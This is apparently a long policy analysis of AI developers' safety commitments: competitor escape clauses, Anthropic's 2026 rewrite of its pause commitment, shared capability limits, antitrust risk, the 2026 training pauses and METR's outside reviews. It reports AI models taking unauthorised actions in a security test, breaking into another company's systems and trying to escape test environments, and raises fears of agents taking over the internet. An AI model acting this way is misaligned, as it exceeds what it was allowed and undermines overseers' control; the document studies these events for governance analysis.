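Now suppose that proceeding alone is worth 4, perhaps because the first company to automate its research expects to stay ahead permanently. Proceeding is then worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than holding. Even a developer that is certain its rival will hold does better by proceeding. The rival reasons the same way, so both proceed and each gets 1 instead of 3. Between these cases, the trust needed to justify holding rises steeply. If proceeding alone is worth 2.5, p must be at least ⅔, and if it is worth 3, p must be 1.

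A competitor exception lets a developer proceed if it sees its rival do so. If it sees this immediately, it never holds alone, and its worst payoff rises from 0 to 1. With the original payoffs, holding is then worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, which is at least as good as proceeding, however little the developer trusts its rival. A working exception can therefore let a company that distrusts its rival promise restraint that would otherwise be too risky.

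It can even make holding the better choice when proceeding alone is worth 4. If the rival holds and would follow immediately, neither developer can proceed alone, so the choice is between 3 for both holding and 1 for both proceeding. If the rival needs time to notice, the developer that proceeds gets 4 until the rival follows and 1 afterwards. Proceeding is then better only if the developer can stay hidden for more than two-thirds of the period that matters.

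An exception that lets a developer proceed once a rival has done so depends on judging the rival's conduct correctly. Suppose that at each review a developer has a one in ten chance of wrongly concluding that the other has gone ahead. The chance that neither makes this mistake is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If one does, it invokes its exception and proceeds, which gives the other a real reason to do the same, and each can then truthfully cite the other's conduct. If neither returns to its commitment after proceeding, the chance that both are still holding after four reviews is 43%. An exception with no expiry is therefore more dangerous between rivals than it is for a central bank, because one mistake can permanently end the restraint of both companies.

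OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation reduces false alarms, but it also lengthens the time a careful company holds back alone. Anthropic's 2024 footnote, by contrast, covered a rival that was merely on track to pass a threshold imminently, which allowed a faster response on weaker evidence. No wording removes this trade-off, though better information about rivals would ease it.

The strength of the remaining safeguards also matters. On a hypothetical ten-point scale, OpenAI might be at 8 when another company releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 2. OpenAI could then drop to 3 and still meet the requirement to stay more protective than that company. If other developers copied the clause, the least careful developer would set the minimum standard for all of them.

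OpenAI's other condition, that the adjustment must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, becomes easier to meet as more companies relax their safeguards. Once anyone can get dangerous help from one company, a second company that offers it adds less risk, and a third adds less still. Ten companies could each truthfully say that their own contribution was small. If the first company then repaired its safeguards, the companies that had followed it would still be offering the dangerous help, and OpenAI's clause sets no date by which they would have to stop.

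One company's departure from its commitments can also satisfy an exit condition in another company's policy. After Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments, Google DeepMind could more plausibly say that others were not adopting similar protocols. GovAI worried that companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but thought that, on balance, honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company would not follow.

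### Promising to hold if others do

In its earlier policies, Anthropic promised restraint unless a rival behaved dangerously. In Appendix A of version 3.0, it instead promises to delay only if its rivals are well behind or behaving well. Version 3.4 keeps the same commitments, which cover three situations.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
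- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs, as far as it can tell.
- **A competitor improves.** It adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

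Under the 2024 footnote, a careless company could release Anthropic from its safeguards. Appendix A is more attractive because a group of careful companies can oblige Anthropic to keep up with them, which gives each company some reason to publish evidence of its precautions. Anthropic hopes for this effect, and describes the commitments as a way to avoid an inadvertent race to the bottom.

But if Anthropic and two competitors are close together, and one of those competitors has poor safeguards, Appendix A doesn't require Anthropic to delay. Anthropic has no significant lead, and a single careless competitor means it can't say that all of them are careful. This is probably the situation in which the public would most want somebody to delay.

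Anthropic also has no commitment to delay when it is unsure about its rivals, whereas its earlier policies left the restrictions in place in that case. It concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to determine whether a situation applies, and that it will have to use its judgement. The standard of proof is also high. If each of five competitors independently had a 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all five were would be only 59%, which is too low to count as strong evidence. In the two-developer example, a company needs only an even chance that its rival will hold for it to hold too. Demanding near certainty makes sense if proceeding alone is worth almost 3, so the wording suits a company that thinks it has a lot to gain from racing.

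If two companies adopted the same appendix, each might wait for evidence that the other was holding back. The terms would allow both to hold back or both to proceed, and nothing in the text would make the better outcome more likely. To reach it, one company would have to hold back first, without assurance that the other would follow. A rival cannot base its plans on Anthropic's statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

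The commitments to delay also depend on which models count as highly capable. In February 2026 this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. It now says the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic has to apply this test to its competitors' unreleased models as well as its own, and it has far less evidence about theirs.

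### A shared limit

Developers could avoid some of this guesswork by agreeing on what they are all promising. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before the company teaches it to follow instructions or solve problems. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss, and on both scales a lower value means better prediction.

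On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, quotes the proposal's two principles: the limits should be "evolving", and developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes, who writes about learning technology, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But a limit that rises only after a developer meets a condition can still slow that developer down. The criticism would be right if each company decided for itself when it had met the condition.

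Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). As he describes the plan, developers would individually adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached some milestone. In the two-developer example, a common number would give "hold" the same meaning for both companies, and each could estimate p from figures instead of rumours. Pachocki had published OpenAI's loss trend back to GPT-3.5 even though it might help competitors, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in return. The exchange is modest, but it gives each company information it could not have got from the other's safety policy.

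Kaplan doubted that loss could support a limit by itself. Loss does not capture much of what makes a model capable, and developers could easily game it. In particular, it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A limit on loss would lead companies to put more effort into that stage.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) estimated how much this matters by comparing reasoning models whose weights anyone can download and whose base models had equal perplexity. Their scores on a combined index of benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading closed models, a complete freeze on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that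 it would hold there, and a cap would give companies more reason to find improvements elsewhere. Halving the speed would still be a large effect for a limit that companies can express as a single number.

The number would also need to come from an independent source, as inflation figures do. Each developer calculates its own loss, and the result depends on the text used for the test. Evaluators working inside the companies might check it. Amodei had already committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees, and by late November the company had begun working with some.

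Amodei's proposals of November 30 give a rough idea of how much a developer's restraint depends on whether others are bound too. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for legislation that would bind everyone. The company is therefore willing to recommend a shared wait about four to six times as long as the one it will accept alone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the 14 days hopelessly inadequate for preventing AI systems from rapidly improving their successors. That may be right, but anyone with access to Anthropic's records could check whether it kept the commitment by counting the days, which is not true of the exits in the table.

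This leaves open what happens if a developer outside the arrangement passes the limit. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If American companies adopted a shared limit without such an agreement, they would probably want an exception for Chinese models. They would then face the same problems of observation and false alarms with a rival that had made no commitment.

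### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that want to raise each other's confidence would normally talk, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to release better products more slowly is an obvious candidate for prohibition. A company may set its own limit after watching its rivals, because that involves no agreement. Kaplan's word "individually" is therefore important, although a court can infer an agreement from conduct if companies act together after one of them has invited the rest.

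In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

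Good intentions may not be much of a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, saying that was a question for Congress. AI developers have a better argument if they agree on a safety standard that any company can meet, and then compete freely within it, than if they simply agree to go slower, which looks more like the engineers' ban.

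Conditional promises may also raise antitrust concerns. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, told investors on a public call that the company would stop undercutting its only major rival, but would start again if the rival didn't respond in kind. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. The case concerned prices and had no safety purpose, so it is far from a precedent for Appendix A. But a developer's public statement that it will hold back if its competitors do has a similar form, and the more precisely the developer words it, the more it resembles an offer.

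Legal suspicion of agreements between competitors is well founded. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of having agreed to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. Firms can agree to slow work on safeguards as well as on products, and outsiders may struggle to tell which they have done. A statutory limit avoids most of this difficulty because companies obeying the same statute don't need to agree with one another, though the legislature would still have to write the escape clauses.

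## Anthropic's 2026 replacement of its pause commitment

Anthropic gave up its pause commitment before it faced the situation it feared, in which it stopped alone and careless rivals set the pace. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

### What went and what replaced it

Earlier versions of the policy tied each capability threshold to safeguards that Anthropic had to have in place before it went further. Version 3.0 still has thresholds, but each now comes with a list of Anthropic's own plans and a list of its recommendations for the whole industry. The two lists are similar for the milder dangers but very different for the worst, as three of the four thresholds show.

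| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as those of May 2025 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams to make new kinds | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on specific threats | A strong argument that even well-funded teams are unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the model |
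| Automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Ambitious security research, full logging of AI development, regular tests of the model's behaviour, outside review | A strong argument that neither a leading state nor the company's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

Anthropic expected to meet the industry standard continuously for the lowest of these thresholds. For the highest, it wrote that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

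Two kinds of document replaced the pause commitment. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the company's goals, and the company publicly grades its progress toward them. Anthropic promised to try not to weaken a goal simply because it had failed to achieve it. Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a serious risk in absolute terms, even if its contribution looks small compared with that of rivals' models. Outsiders must review a report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and its redactions would prevent readers from judging its conclusions.

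Under version 3.0, Anthropic could conclude that its model posed a high risk of catastrophe, publish that conclusion, get the necessary approvals and continue. The 2023 version would have required it to stop once it reached that conclusion.

### Karnofsky's case

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, led the rewrite. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for a new policy the next month. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and one critic was astonished that so few people in the debate had mentioned the money at stake.

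Karnofsky said that a voluntary pause had never been a main aim of these policies. He had wanted them to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. None of this required an unbreakable promise. A company that would be embarrassed to miss a public target would work hard to meet it.

He thought this had worked well when the target was difficult but achievable. To make Claude resist attempts to extract weapons advice, Anthropic needed help from many departments and from the partner companies that host its models. Because the goal was public and the leadership supported it, the staff responsible could get time from colleagues who had other priorities.

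Security went less well. Staff concentrated on a few measures, such as limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, and may have neglected duller ones. They also disagreed about what the standard required, with some believing that it required protecting the weights from skilled employees with authorised access. Karnofsky thought this unrealistic in the time available. In May 2025, eight days before applying the standard for the first time, Anthropic changed it to exclude such employees. The earlier wording seems to support the stricter reading. If that reading was correct, Anthropic probably could not have met the old standard on time.

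The next levels were much harder. Staff understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once a model could greatly help a state weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that security in time without halting development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that it would have much the same effect. In a report Anthropic cited, the research organisation RAND called its own highest security standard "currently not possible" and expected that meeting it would require help from national security agencies.

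Karnofsky found that such distant targets did not motivate people. They could either gamble on long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline never came. He compared this to running five kilometres, which he would do faster if he aimed for a personal record than if he aimed for a world record.

His most serious complaint was that the promise distorted the company's judgement of risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, at great commercial cost and with, he thought, little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He did not think this had led the company to make an unreasonable decision, but he wanted people to be able to write a Risk Report without knowing that an honest answer might force the company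 to stop work.

Karnofsky had also expected danger to become clear at some identifiable point, early enough for governments to act. Instead, the evidence on biological risk was still ambiguous nine months after Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards, and he expected it to stay that way for a long time. A company that paused then would be asking others to make sacrifices on evidence that had not convinced them. He thought it would look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. He also thought a company near the front would be more persuasive when it asked for a general slowdown.

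Karnofsky did not rule out a unilateral pause. He had written a private document about the circumstances that might call for one, but he doubted he could describe them precisely enough to bind the company.

### Why Anthropic did not invoke its escape clause

Anthropic could have kept its pause commitment and used the competitor exception already in the policy if the need arose. Karnofsky accepted that this would not obviously have been a mistake.

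He preferred a rewrite partly for practical reasons. Without one, staff would have had both an official plan that the company did not expect to carry out and an achievable one. To prevent confusion, managers would have had to tell staff clearly to ignore the official plan when deciding what to work on.

He also disagreed with people who expected an invocation to cause useful public alarm. Because the evidence was still ambiguous, he thought nobody would act, and other developers would learn they could drop a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient. He thought waiting until the last moment, which might be soon, would make this worse.

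This argument is hard to reconcile with his account of the pressure on risk assessments. An escape clause restrains a company only if using it harms the company. If Anthropic could have invoked the clause without consequences, it had an easy way out of the pause and less reason to fear crossing a threshold. The likely explanation is that employees and supporters would have objected strongly, even if governments had not. Karnofsky noted that people treated the policy as a hard promise despite its exceptions. Anthropic angered those people once by rewriting the policy, but it might have angered them each time it used an exception.

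Anthropic also could not truthfully have invoked the exception in February 2026, because the exception required a dangerous rival and Anthropic had just written that the situation it feared had not arisen. It could, however, amend the policy whenever its board agreed.

### What people thought they had been promised

Anthropic employees had told Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic, more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to a mast. These conversations began with his complaint that Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. Employees disputed that such a promise existed and pointed to the RSP as the explicit commitment he should hold them to.

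Habryka mainly objected that if Anthropic had meant to pause only while other companies accepted similar limits, it could easily have written that condition into the policy. Karnofsky replied that his own writing had always discussed escape clauses. Habryka accepted this about Karnofsky but not about his colleagues. Another reader pointed out that in 2024 Karnofsky had defined these commitments as including a delay "if needed", though the same work contained his sample escape clause.

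An Anthropic researcher had once defended the policy by saying it made the conditions for a pause very clear. Habryka answered that it had left out the most important condition, whether the leadership would still think a pause was a good idea when the time came. He argued that if the company could change a commitment whenever its leaders disagreed with it, it should have described the RSP as an internal document published for transparency.

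Other critics said people had relied on the promise, including when they chose their careers. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the link between danger and stopping. Karnofsky was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what, and who had acted on it. Habryka described specific conversations, although his account is one person's recollection. Karnofsky conceded that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself.

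Anyone relying on the 2023 policy could see that the board was able to amend it, so a careful reader would have expected amendments. But in the same policy, Anthropic rejected the argument that other companies' risks could excuse its own. The reader therefore had little reason to expect an amendment that reversed this position.

The strongest practical defence of the change is that leaving in place a promise nobody intends to keep also misleads people. GovAI took roughly this view, while Mowshowitz reported that many observers saw a broken promise. These views are compatible, since Anthropic may have been right to withdraw the promise in 2026 even if it was wrong to make it so firmly in 2023.

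### Temptation, learning or repair

Each of Karnofsky's arguments fits a different reason for departing from a promise, so they are worth testing separately.

The difficulty of the security targets was foreseeable. Karnofsky admitted that he had thought protection against states looked unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon, and had hoped that people would work something out. Anthropic also said it had expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then. If the company had made that help a condition in the 2023 policy, it could have said in 2026 that the condition had not been met. Instead, it announced the assumption only when it withdrew the promise.

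Slow regulation does not explain much of the rewrite either. Anthropic named the political climate as one of three causes, but Karnofsky said he had not recently discovered that strong regulation was unlikely. He attributed the change mostly to flaws in the policy's design.

The discovery that the biological evidence was ambiguous is a better reason to change how a developer tests a threshold than to remove the consequence of crossing it. When nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a policy has to assign the burden of that uncertainty. The old RSP placed it on the developer, while Version 3.0 lets the developer proceed but requires it to describe the uncertainty.

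The remaining problem, distorted risk assessments, seems to be a real fault in a badly drawn rule. Anthropic decided whether a threshold had been crossed, and it was also the company that would have to pause if one had. It could have fixed this by letting someone else decide or by dropping the commitment to pause, and it dropped the commitment. A company that had simply given in to commercial pressure would have done the same, so outsiders can't tell from this choice whether Anthropic was repairing the rule or giving in.

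The timing counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour. It made the change openly, with a long explanation, when it did not believe that any model had crossed the higher thresholds. This resembles the Federal Reserve's scheduled review more than a change of rule during an inflation. But the company's leaders could see the threshold coming, and the promise had already had much of its effect, since other developers had copied the policy and legislators had drawn on it. A developer with a time-inconsistency problem would want to abandon its promise at about that point.

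The rewrite was probably an honest attempt to fix the policy that went further than the evidence justified. The evidence supported more achievable targets, better tests and an outside judge. Anthropic based its decision to drop the unilateral pause on a prediction about rivals, although it had considered the same problem in 2023 and reached the opposite conclusion.

### Four revisions in five months

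Anthropic had amended the new policy four times by July. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not show the amendments steadily loosening it.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | Clarified the AI research threshold; made explicit that the company may pause in other cases | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; required regular briefings for the Trust | Reduced it |
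| 3.3 | May 26 | Redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Redefined the AI research threshold again; showed complete Risk Reports to fewer staff; required public notice of every redaction | Mixed |

It is hard to say whether the May change raised or lowered the threshold. In February, a model would have crossed it by significantly helping an expert-backed team to make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May, the model has had to replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. That is probably a harder test to meet, but the weapon now needs to be only about as destructive as COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to cross. Anthropic also suggested comparing the team's prospects with those it would have if the best AI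 models of 2023 were the only ones available, so that a rival's new release cannot make the threshold harder to cross.

By July the AI research threshold had become complicated. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, as long as automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further.

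Double the rate means two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods, for a combined gain of 3 × 3, or ninefold. At double the rate, it would gain 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a single year.

### From the summer pause to the threshold finding

At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, its first known pause under the new policy. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traced the decision to two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

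Anthropic used part of the time to build a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape or exploit a test environment. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April onwards and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

Both companies paused because of something a model had done, not because of a capability score. Discretion had an advantage here, since a policy based only on capability thresholds might not have required either pause. But it also left outsiders unable to plan around Anthropic's pause, because they heard about it weeks after the incidents that prompted it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

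Later that month, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI developers had to slow down. He wrote that progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in also worried him. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

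Seven months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop alone, its chief executive argued that the time to slow down had come. He thought the 2023 calls for a slowdown had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but that by 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic took only one of his three proposed steps unilaterally, which was to admit outside evaluators. The other two required agreement within the industry and between governments.

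On November 10, in an amended filing for its share listing, Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

This finding is the best test so far of Karnofsky's claim that people will assess risk more honestly when their conclusions cannot halt the company. Under the previous policy, a finding of dramatic acceleration in AI research would probably have required Anthropic to have security against state-backed hackers, which it did not expect to achieve. Under the new policy, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on expectation alone. That supports Karnofsky's claim, but Anthropic may have had other reasons for the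 declaration. METR had just published similar evidence, and a company that hides an important fact from investors can expect lawsuits.

The finding required much less than it would have before. It triggered the rule on outside reviews and the company's plans for that threshold. It could require a delay only if Anthropic was clearly ahead or all of its relevant competitors were demonstrably careful. Because the leading American developers were so close together, Anthropic could easily have argued that it had no significant lead.

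### What Anthropic delayed in November

Amodei announced further restraint on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. News reports disagreed about what he had announced. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Lotz described a delay in training. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) described a pause in general release. Nolan described a paused release in one sentence and postponed training in the next.

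The essay in fact covered several separate measures, and their terms differ.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | What would end the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Enough progress on safety and security to satisfy Anthropic |
| General release of new frontier models | No period announced | Better classifiers for detecting misuse |
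| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | No period announced | Further testing and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days after training | The end of the period |

The six-week period applies only to the pretraining delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) also applied it to the public release and to employees' use of the model, but in the passage it quotes, Amodei ties the release pause to the quality of the classifiers and gives no date. He wrote that the classifiers had not yet reached the standard that more capable models require. He described the restriction on employees in the past tense, so it may already have ended. The 14-day wait is an experiment.

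Even the pretraining delay is shorter in practice than it looks, because smaller research projects continued and Amodei expected them to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). The company planned to use the delay to fix security flaws, build restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, and clean the data and exercises it trains its models on. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff from model-building teams to safety and security work. This transfer may matter more than the delay because it can continue after training starts.

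After their early rise, Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. The gain does not show that investors like pauses. Nolan noted that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, and the shares had been trading for less than two weeks.

### What restraint without a rule can show

These pauses count against the crudest prediction one could draw from Kydland and Prescott, that a developer free to choose will always go ahead. McCallum made a similar point about central banks. Anthropic held back a training run when no outsider had required it to, in a race where it considered six weeks substantial. The episode also weakens the argument that a leading developer cannot risk stopping even briefly.

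The pretraining delay was at least six weeks, which is little evidence about longer stops. Karnofsky thought that meeting the old policy's security targets might take a pause of several years. If the November finding would have triggered those targets, the old rule demanded far more restraint than Anthropic chose when it was free to decide. That comparison overstates the old rule's effect, because Karnofsky did not believe that any leading company would stop for long because of such a policy. An actual delay of six weeks protects people better than a pause of several years that a company would have cancelled. But nobody knows whether Anthropic would have cancelled the whole pause or, to avoid embarrassment, paused for, say, six months.

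The company's motives are hard to read as well. It acted after rogue behaviour by its own and a rival's models, a public letter from more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, and a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had also declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Democrats had won the House of Representatives that month, and their leader had promised to make AI regulation a priority. A developer that cared only about its reputation and the coming legislation might have announced the same six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but added that it sometimes doesn't, and that it sometimes has no choice, for reasons that are not obvious from outside.

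Outsiders also have to take the length of the delay partly on trust. Anthropic announced at the end of November that it had moved a training run from November to January, but it had not previously published the original date. A developer whose computing cluster or data was not ready could describe the resulting delay as caution. There is no sign that this happened here, and evaluators working inside the company could check the original plans.

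The larger limitation is that the announcement gives other people little to plan around. A rival that wants to slow down if Anthropic does has a date in January to work with, but nothing after it. A legislator deciding whether a law is necessary knows that Anthropic paused twice in 2026, but not what would make it pause in 2027. A researcher considering a job there can't tell whether Anthropic will delay its next dangerous model until the safeguards are ready.

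Amodei gave no measure of the progress that would end the delay. If training begins in January, outsiders will learn that the company was satisfied, but not whether it met the standard it had in mind in November or lowered that standard.

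## What would make a departure both possible and costly

An escape clause would have required Anthropic to publish, before the delay began, its standard for resuming training. The economic and legal findings suggest that a workable clause has eight parts: a named trigger, a limit on who may invoke it, evidence for an outside reviewer, public notice, a penalty for using it, safeguards that stay in force, an expiry date and conditions for return. AI developers already have most of these in some form, but they still face almost no penalty for departing from their commitments.

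### The trigger and who may invoke it

An escape clause should specify triggers that outsiders can check and list the pressures that never justify a departure. New Zealand's inflation agreement did both, excusing the central bank for missing its target because of tax changes or livestock disease, but not because of wage claims. The merger contract in *Akorn* also specified facts that outsiders could check, so the judge could rule without examining Fresenius's motives.

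OpenAI's exception for a rival's dangerous system has a trigger that is fairly close to checkable. Developers' escape clauses mostly concern rivals or global emergencies, and none covers a faulty test, which may be the most common honest reason for departing from a commitment. A developer that finds a fault in its test has to amend its policy instead, and amendments have no end date.

Nobody who stands to gain from a launch should be able to invoke the escape clause alone. In Rogoff's model, a strict central banker helps only if the government can't easily replace the banker. Similarly, a safety officer's consent is not enough if the chief executive can dismiss the officer. Anthropic already requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on the risk from rivals' models. If it required their approval for every departure, nobody would have to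 decide how heavily a report relied on that risk.

### Evidence for an outside reviewer

Halac and Yared's escape clause works because headquarters audits large requests and can refuse them. Anthropic has outside reviewers, but they can't refuse anything.

Under version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic sends reviewers a Risk Report with almost nothing removed, within a week of sending it to the board, and asks them to publish comments within 30 days. The reviewers assess the report's reasoning and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not be related to, dating or living with anyone who works there. A third party also checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer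 make their decision before the review, and a negative review doesn't oblige them to change it.

METR has done most of this work so far. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that dealt with AI automating research (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion largely because of later evidence, including its own tests. A reviewer with only the company's document could have found the bad argument, but would have had trouble telling whether the conclusion was true.

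METR saw much more for the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August 12 and October 29 Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers, but not the models themselves. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", the factor in its threshold. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

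METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accordingly found that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

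"Plausible" may be the most an honest reviewer could have said. In October, METR used benchmarks to measure the speed-up. Its main estimate was 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Estimates this uncertain can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic could not have shown that its July models were below the threshold, and METR could not have shown that they were above it, so the result would have depended on which of them had the burden of proof. A clause therefore has to state what happens when the reviewer can't tell whether the threshold has been crossed.

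### Who controls what the reviewer publishes

Anthropic's power over METR's reviews has varied. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic edit the summary. A month later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic block publication, although Anthropic didn't remove anything.

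| METR's work in 2026 | What it worked from | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | Company answers, benchmark scores and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Internal Risk Report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Assessment of AI research, November | Private report, internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
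| Embedded team, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | No veto; redactions only in categories fixed in advance |

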